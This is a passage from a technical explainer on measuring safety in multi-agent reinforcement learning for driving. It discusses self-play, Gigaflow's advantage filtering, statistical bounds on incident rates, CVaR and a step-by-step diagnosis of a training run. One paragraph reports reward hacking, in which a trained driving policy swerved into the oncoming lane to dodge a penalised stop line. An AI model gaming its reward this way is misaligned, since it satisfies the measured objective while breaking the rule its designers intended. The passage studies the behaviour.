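Self-play tests are also easier, because every car meets only copies of itself. When the June team put a single learned car among recorded human traffic, the collision rate of the policy trained without human data rose from 1.0% to 2.7%. Some of these collisions were unavoidable because the recorded cars cannot react, but the team judged the learned car to be at fault in 2.1% of scenes. The at-fault rate was 0.7% for the policy trained with 30 minutes of human data.

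Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, found the same weakness on a new benchmark of Waymo scenes. The score is zero if a car misses its goal, leaves the road or causes a collision, and otherwise depends on how smooth and well-placed its driving is. In 1,000 random scenes, a self-play policy scored 65 out of 100 among self-play traffic and 53 among recorded human traffic. In 1,000 scenes chosen for their difficult interactions, it scored 59 and 37.

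A collision rate can also hide differences in severity, because it counts a gentle touch the same as a violent crash. The June study estimated how abruptly each at-fault collision changed the car's speed. The policy trained without human data had 213 such collisions, and in 23.3% of them the change exceeded 15 miles per hour, the level above which serious injury becomes much more likely. A policy trained with human data had 62, with 2.0% above that level. The number of collisions fell by 71%, while the number of severe ones fell from about 50 to about one. Both policies were trained on a reward that subtracts one point for any collision, regardless of severity.

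### A higher score with more collisions

Marvi and colleagues ran the October study in the table. During training, half of their agents earned extra reward for making nearby agents less certain of what to do, which exposed the others to harder situations. The main score, the share of agents that reach their goal without a collision, rose from 99.29% to 99.41%, which cut the failure rate by 17%, as the paper notes. But in the same comparison, collisions rose by 17% and off-road driving by 30%.

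The published averages and standard deviations over four seeds support the rise in collisions at least as well as the rise in score. If 2.25% of agents collided, at most 97.75% could have reached their goals without colliding. The published score is higher than that, so the collision rate and the score must be based on different definitions.

The collision rate rose by 0.33 percentage points, while the share of agents that failed to finish fell by only 0.04 points, from 0.24% to 0.20%. Marvi and colleagues argue that the extra collisions came from active attempts to reach the goal, and that the score is more informative than the collision rate because overcautious cars can keep their collision rate low by never arriving. Their objection to raw collision rates is sound, but it explains little of the increase here because so few additional agents finished.

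In the same study, the team ranked the 113,000 agents by the policy's uncertainty about them. The combined rate of collisions, off-road driving and unfinished trips was 1.01% in the most certain tenth and 14.96% in the least certain tenth. An experimenter with time to inspect only a few hundred episodes should therefore start with those containing the most uncertain agents.

More training on randomly chosen scenes is an inefficient way to fix the remaining failures, because most scenes are already easy. In *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving*, Koprulu, Paz and colleagues (2026) instead selected scenes that the policy could still learn from, and reached a 99% success rate a billion steps earlier than with random selection. This method changes the mix of training scenes as the policy improves, so the training curve can be misleading in the same way as when traffic demand changes.

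Wei, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *CounterPlay* that most remaining failures of a well-trained self-play policy are timeouts, in which a car keeps yielding or gets stuck. More aggressive driving would solve many of these but make things worse for other drivers. Their method therefore returns to a point before the failure, tries several driving styles from cautious to aggressive, and learns only from attempts that reach the goal safely. It also rejects an attempt if any other vehicle crashes or leaves the road when that vehicle did not in the original run, or does so earlier.

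## City-scale self-play: measuring very rare incidents

The policy trained on nine-second Waymo scenes earned a near-perfect average return but crashed about once every 10 kilometres. In the same month, February 2025, a team at Apple reported that self-play cars from its Gigaflow system drove more than 3 million kilometres between incidents (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025, *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*).

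Gigaflow runs 38,400 simulated worlds at once on eight graphics processors, with up to 150 agents in each. The agents start at random places on variants of eight synthetic city maps and drive to random goals. One shared policy controls all of them, from heavy trucks to pedestrians, and learns by PPO. A full training run covers 1.6 billion kilometres, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days. The team estimates that training costs less than $5 per million kilometres, which puts a full run at less than $8,000.

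Each agent earns a point for reaching a goal and loses points for collisions, leaving the road, running red lights and uncomfortable driving. The weights on most of these terms are random. A collision at $v$ metres per second, for example, costs

$$\alpha+0.1\,v$$

points, where the simulator draws $\alpha$ between 0 and 3 for each agent in each episode. At 10 metres per second, a crash costs the most careless driver 1 point and the most careful one 4. The policy receives the weights of the agent it controls but not those of anybody else, so a car can't tell whether the driver coming towards it is reckless. After training, the experimenters can choose a driving style by setting the weights.

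Random weights also make the average return over all agents hard to interpret, because the same crash lowers it four times as much when it happens to the most careful driver as when it happens to the most careless one.

### Most samples teach almost nothing

PPO makes an action more or less likely according to its advantage, which is how much better or worse things went than expected. The expectation comes from a critic, which here receives only what one agent observes. If $V(o_t)$ is its estimate at step $t$, the surprise in one step and the advantage are

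$$\delta_t=r_t+\gamma V(o_{t+1})-V(o_t),\qquad \hat A_t=\sum_{l\ge 0}(\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{t+l}$$

With Gigaflow's settings, $\gamma=0.999$ and $\lambda=0.95$, a surprise 20 steps after an action, or six seconds later, still counts 35%.

As training goes on, ordinary driving, such as following a straight road between two intersections, comes to dominate the data. The critic often predicts its outcome well, so the advantage is close to zero and the sample hardly changes the policy. Processing it takes as long as processing a near miss. The remedy that Cusumano-Towner and colleagues devised, advantage filtering, works as follows:

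1. Collect a batch of driving with the current policy and calculate the advantage of every sample.
2. Find the largest advantage in the batch, ignoring signs, and call it $A_{\max}$.
3. Update a running average of these maxima, $\bar A\leftarrow 0.25\,A_{\max}+0.75\,\bar A$.
4. Discard every sample whose advantage is smaller than $0.01\,\bar A$, again ignoring signs.
5. Run PPO on the samples that remain.

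An invented batch of ten samples has the advantages 0.004, −0.011, 0.008, −0.002, 0.015, 0.001, −0.019, 0.006, 0.31 and −2.8. The last comes from a car that pulled out and hit another. If the running average was 2.0, it becomes $0.25\times2.8+0.75\times2.0=2.2$, and the threshold is 0.022. The first eight samples fall below the threshold in magnitude and are dropped. They make up only 2% of the batch's total absolute advantage, so dropping them changes the update little and reduces its computation to a fifth.

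The filter selects steps where the outcome was much better or worse than the critic predicted, whether or not there was a crash. Once a car is going too fast to stop, the critic's estimate already accounts for the impact, so the last steps before it may have small advantages. The large advantages occur when the estimate drops sharply and in the seconds before that, when the driver could still have acted differently.

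Filtering could also discard something useful. A thousand samples with an advantage of +0.01 would together outweigh the crash in the example, and all of them would fall below the threshold. In practice this doesn't seem to have hurt. The filter discarded about 80% of samples on average and raised training speed from 0.53 to 1.2 million steps per second. (It discarded over 90% early in training, which is odd if the problem is that good drivers produce dull data. Perhaps the largest surprises were then so large that 1% of them was a high bar.)

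The team also trained with and without the filter on about 30% of the full computing budget. Without it, the cars levelled off at a much lower score on one benchmark and failed to reach up to 5% of their goals in time. The filtered run got through more driving in the same number of hours, but speed probably doesn't fully explain the difference, because the unfiltered run had stopped improving. *SHRED* (Chang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) later replaced the cut-off with random sampling that favours stretches of driving with larger advantages.

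Some skills still came very late. In one test, an obstruction forced several motorway lanes to merge into one. After a billion training steps, only cars on the right got through. After five billion, cars in the leftmost lane usually failed, and after 100 billion, all cars succeeded reliably. The team plotted success separately for each car in each trial. An overall success rate would not have shown that the failures were concentrated on one side of the road.

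### Three million kilometres, and under what conditions

For the long test, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues changed the simulator in several ways.

| Setting | Training | Long test |
|---|---|---|
| Road users per world | Up to 150 | 50 |
| Decisions per second | 3.3 | 15 |
| Random disturbances to vehicle motion | Yes | No |
| Traffic lights | Random timing, some missing | Regular |
| Vehicle length | 0.8–7 m | 2–5.5 m |
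| Collision weight $\alpha$ | Random, 0 to 3 | 3 for everyone |

They also made vehicles appear 10 centimetres larger on each side, which leaves an extra margin. Under these conditions, a car drove an average of over 3 million kilometres, or 17.5 years of continuous driving, between incidents. Incidents include collisions and leaving the road, but not running a red light.

A test episode lasts ten minutes, so 17.5 years is about 920,000 episodes. If the penalty for a typical crash is 4 points, crashes lower the average return per episode by 0.000004. A policy that crashed ten times as often would lower it by about 0.00004. Reaching a single goal earns 1, so the difference between the two policies is too small to see on a reward curve.

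Incidents were so rare that extremely rare simulator bugs dominated the collision and off-road counts. Some maps had gaps between neighbouring lanes, a few under a millimetre wide, and a car passing over one could count as having left the road. The team repeatedly watched videos of incidents, picked out those that bad driving hadn't caused, fixed the code and trained again. During training they also treated any point within 15 centimetres of the road surface as on the road.

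For comparison, the paper cites one police-reported crash per 829,000 kilometres for human drivers in the United States. The simulated cars drove almost four times as far between incidents, even though the simulator also counts scrapes too minor to report to the police. But they averaged only 20 kilometres an hour, could detect nearby traffic through walls, and shared the road with 49 other drivers that were all set to give safety the most weight allowed.

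### How much driving proves a low rate

Suppose incidents happen independently at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per kilometre. The number of incidents in $n$ kilometres then follows a Poisson distribution, and the probability of none is

$$P(0)=e^{-\lambda n}$$

Any rate that makes this probability smaller than 5% is hard to reconcile with an incident-free test. The limit is where $e^{-\lambda n}=0.05$, which gives $\lambda n=\ln 20\approx 3$, or

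$$\lambda\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The rule of three from the eight-car example applies here, with kilometres in place of car-episodes. To show with 95% confidence that a policy has less than one incident per 3 million kilometres, an experimenter needs 9 million incident-free kilometres. A fleet of 100 real cars, each driving 200 kilometres a day, would take 15 months to cover that distance. Showing that a policy beats the human figure of one incident per 829,000 kilometres would take 2.5 million incident-free kilometres.

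A policy must be much better than the limit to have a good chance of passing such a test. Even one that averages 12 million kilometres between incidents, four times the required distance, would have at least one incident in 9 million kilometres more than half the time. In a simulator, it makes more sense to keep driving after an incident and count how many occur.

The precision of this average depends on the number of incidents, which Cusumano-Towner and colleagues don't report. If the average of 3 million kilometres came from four incidents, the 95% interval would run from 1.2 to 11 million kilometres. With 100 incidents, it would run from 2.5 to 3.7 million. Recording 100 incidents would take 300 million kilometres of driving, which Gigaflow could probably simulate in about eight days on the training hardware, even allowing for the more frequent decisions.

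Driving further narrows the interval only for the roads and drivers in the test. Gigaflow's eight original maps have 136 kilometres of road, so 3 million kilometres of driving would cover each stretch an average of about 22,000 times. Wu, Rangesh and colleagues (2026), who built a competing simulator, point out in *TerraZero* that Gigaflow's world has no construction zones, clusters of crashed vehicles or jaywalking pedestrians. More driving in that world would not show how the cars handle them.

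### Safe driving from an averaged objective

Each Gigaflow agent maximized an ordinary expected return, without CVaR or a limit on the number of crashes. Averaging in the training objective, as opposed to the plot, therefore need not prevent safe driving.

The algorithm can learn from crashes even when they barely change the average reward. Each crash enters the update as an individual sample with a large negative advantage, and the filter keeps uneventful samples from using up computing time. Training also kept producing dangerous situations, because it included careless drivers and random disturbances and allowed only 3.3 decisions a second. Up to 5% of agents were occasionally blind to other vehicles, and up to 10% sometimes braked hard for no reason. The figure of 3 million kilometres comes from a very cautious setting of the policy, in a much easier world than the one it was trained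 in.

The designers still had to work around the objective in places. Discounting makes agents impatient. With $\gamma=0.999$ and steps of 0.3 seconds, waiting ten seconds at a red light reduces the value of a 1-point goal by about 0.03, while waiting two minutes reduces it by 0.33. An agent that loses 0.2 points for running the light should therefore wait ten seconds but not two minutes. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues never let a red light last longer than ten seconds in training. The cars also handled much longer lights in tests, perhaps because they never had the chance to learn that running one could be worth the penalty.

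### Careful cars among careful cars

Giving every car the highest collision weight makes the tested car safer, and it also removes the careless drivers who might have hit it. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026), a later project that followed Gigaflow's approach, shows how much removing careless drivers can matter. The researchers drew each car's collision weight at random between 0 and 1 and recorded who collided with whom in the last tenth of training. In the table, a careless car is one with a weight below 0.1, and the last column is the share of collisions divided by the share of pairs.

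| Pair of cars | Share of pairs | Share of collisions | Relative collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both careless | 1% | 8% | 8.0 |
| One careless | 18% | 41% | 2.3 |
| Neither careless | 81% | 51% | 0.6 |

A car that isn't careless is therefore three to four times as likely to collide with a careless car as with another car that isn't careless. Sisask and colleagues suggest that avoiding a collision depends on both drivers.

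Cars that learned together also share habits. The Tartu team set up 63 encounters between a car on a main road and one on a side road with a line where it should give way. There were no collisions, but in 59% of cases the car on the main road let the other go first. When the experimenters hid the line from the cars, the outcome changed in just one encounter. The cars had their own way of settling who goes first, and it worked because both followed it. A human on the main road would expect the other car to wait. (By the rule of three, 63 encounters without a collision are also consistent with a collision rate of nearly 5%.)

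Gigaflow's erratic drivers should make its cars less dependent on such cooperation, and the team also tested the cars among other kinds of drivers. In 44,097 Waymo scenes, where a simple formula controlled the other vehicles, the policy had 187 collisions. The team reviewed them all and judged only five to be both avoidable and the policy's fault. In the rest, either the car was already in a collision when the scene began, typically with a pedestrian, or another vehicle made the collision unavoidable, for instance by swerving into the car.

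The five avoidable collisions occurred in scenes that cover less than 100 metres each and less than 4,400 kilometres altogether. That makes at least one avoidable collision per 880 kilometres, over 3,000 times the rate in the long test. The Waymo scenes contain sensor errors and probably more difficult encounters than average driving, so the other drivers' behaviour explains only part of the gap. In 1,118 scenes from another benchmark, nuPlan, the team blamed none of the 15 collisions on its policy. Those scenes total at most 112 kilometres, so this result rules out only rates above about one per 37 kilometres.

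Cars trained against recorded human traffic also do worse with unfamiliar partners. Cornelisse and colleagues trained such cars in their June 2026 study of self-play with a little human data. The cars caused collisions in 0.2 to 0.3% of scenes with recorded humans, but in 0.8 to 1.2% when they drove among copies of themselves. The recorded drivers can't react, so a car trained only against them has never learned how a reacting driver behaves.

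### Few collisions and a low score in Tartu

Sisask and colleagues want to run their policy on a real car in Tartu, so they trained it on a detailed map of the city. They then tested the policy on three sets of routes in CARLA, a driving simulator that stages dangerous events such as a pedestrian darting into the road. CARLA's driving score multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty factor that shrinks with every violation. The table compares their better-driving model, a Transformer, with Gigaflow. The last four columns give events per kilometre.

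| Routes and policy | Driving score | Route completed | Hit vehicle | Hit pedestrian | Red light | Stop sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing routes, Tartu | 29 | 84% | 0.02 | 0.00 | 2.20 | 0.73 |
| Testing routes, Gigaflow | 93 | 97% | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| LAV, Tartu | 17 | 80% | 0.04 | 0.00 | 3.66 | 2.13 |
| LAV, Gigaflow | 99 | 99% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Longest6, Tartu | 23 | 67% | 0.10 | 0.01 | 2.82 | 0.64 |
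| Longest6, Gigaflow | 92 | 99% | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

The Tartu policy hit other road users about as rarely as Gigaflow did, even though its driving scores were much lower. Most of the difference in scores comes from red lights, stop signs and unfinished routes. On the testing routes, the Tartu policy ran 110 red lights for every vehicle it hit, and CARLA penalizes the two almost equally.

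The team inspected 110 of the red-light violations. About 84% happened because the light changed after the car had crossed the stop line but before it had fully entered the intersection. CARLA counts this as a violation, but the training simulator didn't. The other 16% were reward hacking. In training, a car lost points if it touched the stop line during a red light, and the line covered only the lane leading into the intersection. The policy learned to drive around the line by swerving into the oncoming lane.

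Reward hacking alone would amount to about 0.35 violations per kilometre on the testing routes, 35 times Gigaflow's total. Sisask and colleagues can't explain why Gigaflow's cars did not learn the same trick, since its red-light rules seem very similar. CARLA revealed the problem because it defines a red-light violation differently from the reward. A separate count of violations during training would have missed the problem if it had used the same stop line as the reward.

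The policy had no reason to stop at stop signs on an empty road. The Tartu map doesn't distinguish stop signs from the much more common yield signs, so the team did not penalise crossing either line. In 62% of the 117 recorded violations, there was no other vehicle to give way to. In 24%, the car did yield, but before or after the sign. The remaining 14% were dangerous.

The car's reliance on other drivers' cooperation is evident in the 15 vehicle collisions and the unfinished routes. Twice it failed to yield at a four-way stop, and three times it hit another vehicle while overtaking in the oncoming lane. Sometimes it pulled out to overtake and met an oncoming car, and both braked and stayed stopped. CARLA's drivers don't give way in that situation, as a copy of the policy might have done.

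Collision counts also miss some bad driving. When a pedestrian was crossing at a crosswalk, the policy stopped in 14% of cases, passed behind the pedestrian in 71% and drove across in front in 15%. Nobody was hurt when it cut in front, so an experimenter who counted only collisions would record those cases as successes.

The comparison does not show why Gigaflow did better. The Transformer had a tenth as many parameters and trained on 57 years of driving, compared with Gigaflow's 9,500. Gigaflow had also trained on variants of CARLA's maps, while the Tartu policy had not. In CARLA, Gigaflow's cars hit another vehicle every 12 to 14 kilometres on two of the three sets of routes. The Apple team attributes most of Gigaflow's violations there to flaws in the benchmark, but the collision rate shows that the 3 million kilometres are a poor guide to performance in other traffic.

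### Incident rates from cameras and in lighter traffic

In *Pictura*, Yin, Ramzi and colleagues (July 2026) reported distances between infractions for a similar system. Their main policy drives using simple rendered camera images instead of exact positions, and it practised for about 35 million kilometres. They count running a red light as an infraction, as well as leaving the road and causing a collision.

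| Traffic | At-fault collisions | Off-road | Red lights | Kilometres per infraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 6.3% | 1.8% | 4.3% | 11.4 |
| Medium | 6.0% | 1.8% | 5.8% | 11.6 |
| Light | 5.1% | 2.1% | 7.1% | 27.0 |

The three rates add up to 12.4% in dense traffic and 14.3% in light traffic, yet the distance between infractions is more than twice as long in light traffic. Both can be true if the percentages refer to vehicles, because a car on an emptier road covers more distance in the same time. Whether the driving is better or worse in light traffic then depends on whether infractions are measured per vehicle or per unit of distance.

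A second policy, which received exact positions, drove further between infractions than the camera policy, covering 33.5 kilometres in medium traffic. But it did worse on road layouts from the Waymo data. With all recorded road users present, it collided in 1.5% of cases and left the road in 6.7%, compared with 0.6% and 1.4% for the camera policy. Choosing the policy with the lower incident rate on the training maps would therefore have meant choosing the one that did worse on new roads.

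The incident rate also depends on the driving style the experimenter chooses. Wei and colleagues ran one trained policy at several levels of aggression. The rate at which it caused collisions was 1.92% at the most aggressive setting and 1.79% at the halfway setting, while its overall score was almost the same.

A policy that receives the exact positions of other vehicles, including hidden ones, has a safety advantage that no real car can match. Yin and colleagues tested such a policy and a camera policy at blind corners, where a building or another obstacle could hide an oncoming car. The camera policy slowed down whether or not a car was there. The policy with exact positions accelerated when the hidden road was empty, because its inputs included vehicles that no camera could have seen. Gigaflow's cars had the same advantage throughout their 3 million kilometres of driving.

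## How to diagnose a training run

When the average return of a group of learning cars drops during training, traffic may have become heavier, another car may have changed its behaviour, or the cars may be crashing more often. An experimenter can test these explanations in eight steps. The first five need only the training records. The other three need saved policies and new simulations, so they take more computation but reveal more about the causes.

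| Step | Record | Compute | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Count events | Every collision and unfinished trip, with the time and the cars involved | Events per car-episode and per kilometre | More crashes, if the rate is unchanged |
| 2. Split the reward | Each term of the reward | Change in each term's average | A flat curve in which speed gains offset crashes |
| 3. Look below the mean | Every car's return in every episode | Worst car's average, low quantiles, CVaR | A decline shared by all cars |
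| 4. Remove the common factor | Scheduled arrivals | Each return minus the other cars' mean, then correlations | Traffic that affects all cars equally |
| 5. Align the plots | Times of policy updates and traffic changes | Averages before and after each change | Changes that came after the dip began |
| 6. Replay matched traffic | All cars' policies before and after the dip | Difference between old and new policies on the same arrivals | Heavier traffic as the whole cause |
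| 7. Freeze all cars but one | The same policies | The remaining learner's curve | Co-learning, if the dip still occurs |
| 8. Mix old and new policies | Policies from many points in training | Collision or win rate for every pairing | Progress that depends on familiar partners |

None of this works if the program stores only averages. Keeping all eight returns from 20,000 episodes takes just 160,000 numbers.

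### Checks on the training records

Policies with similar reward curves can have quite different collision rates. Xu, Sobhy and Alrifaee (2024), in *XP-MARL*, trained five models to drive connected cars through an intersection, and four of them had similar reward curves. The team then tested each model with 15 cars on a larger map. Of those four, the standard algorithm MAPPO had collisions in 1.09% of time steps, and the other three in 0.70 to 0.95%. In the fifth model, the cars decide one after another, in a learned order of priority, and each tells the cars after it what it will do. This model earned the highest reward and had collisions in 0.17% of time steps, but its average speed was 2.2% lower. The team apparently trained each model only once, so luck may explain the smaller differences.

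An experimenter should also count cars that never arrive, because cars that barely move rarely crash. In *CARGO*, Teng, Li and Huang (2026) trained automated cars to merge from a ramp and reported crashes and successful merges alongside the reward curves. In the densest traffic, MAPPO had a crash in 11% of test episodes, but every ramp car merged without a crash in only 12%. In the other 77%, no car crashed but at least one failed to merge. CARGO, the team's own method, had crashes in 4.7% of episodes and success in 31%, which still left 64% with neither.

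Events can also begin and end between two measurements. In *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026) trained a program to defend a simulated computer network against a scripted attacker. In the usual set-up, the attacker moves first in each time step, then the defender moves, and then the simulator calculates the reward. If the attacker takes over a machine and the defender restores it in the same step, the reward is the same as if nothing had happened.

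One of the team's reward functions gives a point for every step that ends with no machine compromised. The best possible defender collects all of these points, yet the attacker still takes over a machine in 90% of steps. The team therefore also recorded the highest number of compromised machines within each step. A traffic simulator that checks for collisions only once per decision could miss brief contacts, just as this reward misses brief compromises.

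Plotting each reward term separately shows gains and losses that offset each other in the total, such as a half-point gain from speed and a half-point loss from collisions. If the terms don't add up to the plotted return, a later operation, such as a cap on the reward, has changed it.

The worst car's average reward lies below the mean even if all cars drive equally well. In the eight-car example, with 100 episodes per point and no crashes, luck alone puts the worst car's average about 0.3 below the mean. A much larger gap, or the same car coming last at many consecutive points, suggests a real difference.

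Removing the common factor from the cars' returns makes their correlations more useful for finding collisions. Suppose two of the eight cars collide only with each other, in 1% of episodes and at a penalty of 50. The raw correlation between their returns is 0.97, barely above the 0.96 expected without crashes. After the experimenter subtracts the other cars' mean from each return, the correlation is 0.77. Without crashes it would be −1/7 (about −0.14), because a good result for one car lowers the relative scores of the others. With a fully shared reward, every difference is zero, so this check can't detect collisions.

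The experimenter can align the plots in the same way as for switches between traffic regimes. The data should be unsmoothed, because a centred running average makes a dip appear to start before the update that caused it.

### CVaR by hand

Conditional value at risk is the average of the worst fraction of outcomes. For returns, where low values are bad, Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, define it as

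$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(X)=\mathbb{E}\big[X\mid X\le \mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(X)\big]$$

where $\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha$, the value at risk, is the $\alpha$-quantile, the value below which a fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes lies. Here are ten invented returns for each of two policies, in ascending order.

| Policy | Returns | Mean | Second-lowest | CVaR, worst 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40, 91, 94, 97, 99, 101, 103, 105, 108, 112 | 95 | 91 | 65.5 |
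| B | 89, 90, 91, 92, 94, 95, 97, 99, 101, 102 | 95 | 90 | 89.5 |

The worst 20% of ten returns are the lowest two, so policy A's CVaR is $(40+91)/2=65.5$. For the worst 25%, the third-lowest return, 94, counts half, which gives $(40+91+47)/2.5=71.2$. The policies' mean returns are equal, and the second-lowest return, a simple estimate of the 20% quantile, is higher for policy A. CVaR includes the crash at 40, which the quantile misses because it doesn't depend on how low the returns below it are.

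In the formula above, $\alpha=0.05$ means the worst 5%, but other papers write the same tail as $\alpha=0.95$. For costs, the worst values are in the upper tail.

Rare crashes can be hard to detect even with CVaR. With one crash per thousand car-episodes, crashes make up only 2% of the worst 5% of returns. In the eight-car example, most of the rest come from heavy traffic. If traffic and noise are normally distributed, the crashes lower this CVaR from 79.0 to 78.3, which is more than the drop of 0.05 in the mean but still easy to overlook. Averaging only the worst 0.1% would isolate the crashes, but it would use just one of every 1,000 returns.

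### Seven reliability measures and a crash

Chan and colleagues measure how reliable a learning algorithm is over time within a training run, between training runs, and between rollouts (repeated tests) of one fixed policy. In each case, they use CVaR to measure risk and the interquartile range, which is the width of the middle half of the data, to measure spread. They measure risk over time in two ways, one for sudden drops and one for slow declines.

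For example, suppose a curve passes through the points

$$90,\ 96,\ 100,\ 98,\ 96,\ 94,\ 92,\ 95$$

The changes from point to point are +6, +4, −2, −2, −2, −2 and +3. The two worst changes average −2, which looks harmless. The drawdown is the distance below the best performance so far. Its values are 0, 0, 0, −2, −4, −6, −8 and −5, and the two worst average −7, so the drawdown reveals a decline made up of small steps.

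Now suppose each point averages the returns of eight cars over 100 episodes. One crash with a penalty of 50 lowers a point by $50/800$, or about 0.06, while ordinary differences in traffic move it by about 1. The last column of the table gives the effect of rare crashes like this one.

| Measure | Calculation | Effect of rare crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Spread across time | Interquartile range of point-to-point changes in a sliding window | Too small to notice |
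| Short-term risk | CVaR of point-to-point changes | Too small, unless many crashes fall in one point |
| Long-term risk | CVaR of drawdown | Too small, unless crashes become common and stay so |
| Spread across runs | Interquartile range of several runs' smoothed curves | Too small to notice |
| Risk across runs | CVaR of the runs' final performance | Too small, although failed runs show up |
| Spread across rollouts | Interquartile range of a fixed policy's returns | Almost none, even without averaging |
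| Risk across rollouts | CVaR of a fixed policy's returns | Visible if each return belongs to one car and the sample includes a crash |

The measures used during training take performance curves as input, and those curves are already averages. An experimenter can still look for crashes by applying the same formulas to a curve of crashes per thousand car-episodes, with the sign reversed.

Risk across rollouts is calculated from individual tests, but it can miss rare failures if there are too few tests. Chan and colleagues ran each final policy 30 times on simulated robot tasks. If one car crashes once in a thousand episodes, 30 tests have only a 3% chance of including a crash.

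Their results show that average performance and reliability can differ. Of five algorithms, SAC and TD3 had the best median performance during training, but their finished policies ranked relatively poorly on both spread and risk across rollouts.

### Average and worst cases in cyber defence

Bates and colleagues used several of these measures to compare reward functions. They trained 25 defenders for each setting and tested each for 1,000 episodes. In the table, the score is the average number of compromised machines per step, including those compromised only briefly, so lower is better. Yawning Titan is a simple simulator, run here with 2 to 50 machines, and MiniCAGE models a small company network.

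| Reward | Yawning Titan, mean | Yawning Titan, worst 5% | MiniCAGE, mean | MiniCAGE, worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point for a clean network | 2.69 | 2.87 | 1.29 | 3.11 |
| The same, with a penalty for the worst outcome | 2.00 | 2.16 | 1.35 | 2.93 |
| Detailed reward with many penalties | 6.21 | 6.52 | 1.41 | 2.02 |

The team concluded that simple rewards produce better and less risky defenders. The Yawning Titan results clearly support this, but in MiniCAGE the simple rewards have slightly better means and clearly worse tails. The event counts are also mixed. With the simplest reward, the attacker disrupted the most important server more often (0.28 times per episode, against 0.03 under the detailed reward) but gained full control of machines in that part of the network far less often (0.33 times against 8.12).

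The simple rewards also gave steadier training curves. Their spread across time was less than a twentieth of the detailed reward's in Yawning Titan and about two-thirds of it in MiniCAGE. Some of this difference may come from the scale of the rewards, because a simple reward stays between −1 and 1 per step while a detailed one can lose a point for each of 50 machines. Chan and colleagues recommend dividing by the range of performance to correct for this, but the cyber-defence study's definition of spread across time doesn't include that step. A steady curve also doesn't show that the defender is good. In Yawning Titan, a reward that only penalised the loss of the entire network gave one of the steadiest curves but the worst defenders, with 10.29 compromised machines on average.

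Only one agent learned in these experiments, so they don't show how the measures behave under co-learning.

### Tests with saved policies

Running the old and new policies on matched traffic, with the same arrivals, shows whether they drive differently but not which car's update made the difference. To find that out, the experimenter can restore one car's old policy at a time while the others keep their new ones. To test whether co-learning causes the dip, the experimenter can retrain one car with the others frozen, as in the comparison of a router with and without a learning neighbour.

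Playing old policies against new ones is common in games, because the reward curve can be useless there. If a win earns 1 and a loss −1, the average return of the two sides in self-play is always zero, however much both improve. *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay* (2026) therefore tracks progress by how stored networks perform against the latest one, and describes this method as simpler and needing less computation than calculating ratings.

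One fixed opponent is not enough, though, because self-play can cycle. As *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) notes, agents can forget how to handle earlier versions of themselves. *ShuttleArena* (2026), a study of simulated badminton, uses a table of win rates between saved policies and a fixed pool of opponents. Later policies usually beat earlier ones, but not always. Each win rate came from 200 rallies, so its standard error is up to 3.5 percentage points, and a 53% win rate would be weak evidence that one policy is better.

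Testing against an old opponent can also make two methods look equally successful without showing which is better. *The Predictive--Optimization Gap in GuanDan Self-Play* (2026) reports ten matched pairs of training runs for two versions of a program that plays a Chinese card game. Both versions improved against a frozen common ancestor, but in direct matches the difference between them fluctuated around zero.

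The same kind of table works for driving, with collisions in place of wins and losses. In this invented example, one car drives among seven others, and each entry is that car's collisions per 1,000 episodes.

| Tested car | Others use early policies | Others use late policies |
|---|---|---|
| Early policy | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| Late policy | 5.0 | 0.5 |

During training, cars meet others at the same stage of training, so the experimenter sees collisions fall from 4.0 to 0.5. But among early drivers, the late policy does worse than the early one. It has become safer only with partners that learned alongside it, much like the Tartu cars, which had their own way of settling who goes first. At these collision rates, estimating each entry would take at least 10,000 episodes.

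### A six-point dip

In a hypothetical run, eight cars learn to merge, each with its own reward and a penalty of 50 for a collision. Their average return is 100 for a long time, then falls to 94 and stays there for 500 episodes. Each possible cause would produce different measurements if it acted alone.

| Reading | Heavier traffic | Another car's update, without crashes | More crashes, same traffic | This run |
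|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled arrivals per hour | Higher | Same | Same | 900, then 1,050 |
| Collisions in 500 episodes | Similar or higher | Same | Higher | 0, then 20 |
| Reward terms | Speed falls for all cars | Speed shifts between cars | Collision term falls | Speed −5.5, collisions −0.5 |
| Returns relative to the other cars | Little change | One car gains, others lose | Cars that crash lose | Car 5 gains, cars 6 and 7 lose |
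| Old policies on the new arrivals | As low as new ones | Higher | Higher | 95, against 94 for new ones |

Heavier traffic explains most of the dip, as the arrivals and the speed term both suggest. The old policies average 100 on the old arrivals and 95 on the new ones, so traffic accounts for five of the six points and leaves one unexplained.

The other point in return comes from the cars' driving. On the same 500 heavy-traffic episodes, the old policies have no collisions and the new ones have 20, so traffic alone doesn't explain the collisions. By the rule of three, the old policies' collision rate is probably below 0.6% of episodes, compared with 4% for the new ones. The one-point difference in return has a standard error of only about 0.12 because the arrivals are matched.

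The policies of cars 6 and 7 are probably not the cause of the collisions, judging by the individual returns on the new arrivals, even though all 20 collisions involve those two cars.

| Car | Old policies | New policies |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95 | 97 |
| 6 | 95 | 90 |
| 7 | 95 | 90 |
| Each of the other five | 95 | 95 |

Cars 6 and 7 each lose 2 points through collisions ($50\times20/500$) and another 3 through braking. Car 5 gains 2. The experimenter then restores one car's old policy at a time. About 20 collisions still occur when car 6 or car 7 has its old policy, but restoring car 5's old policy eliminates them and returns the average to 95.

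The collisions happen because car 5 has learned to cut in, which makes car 6 brake, and car 7 then runs into car 6. Plots aligned to car 5's updates would show the collisions starting after one of those updates. If traffic later returns to its old level, the curve will climb back to about 99, even though the collisions may well continue.

### Heavier penalties

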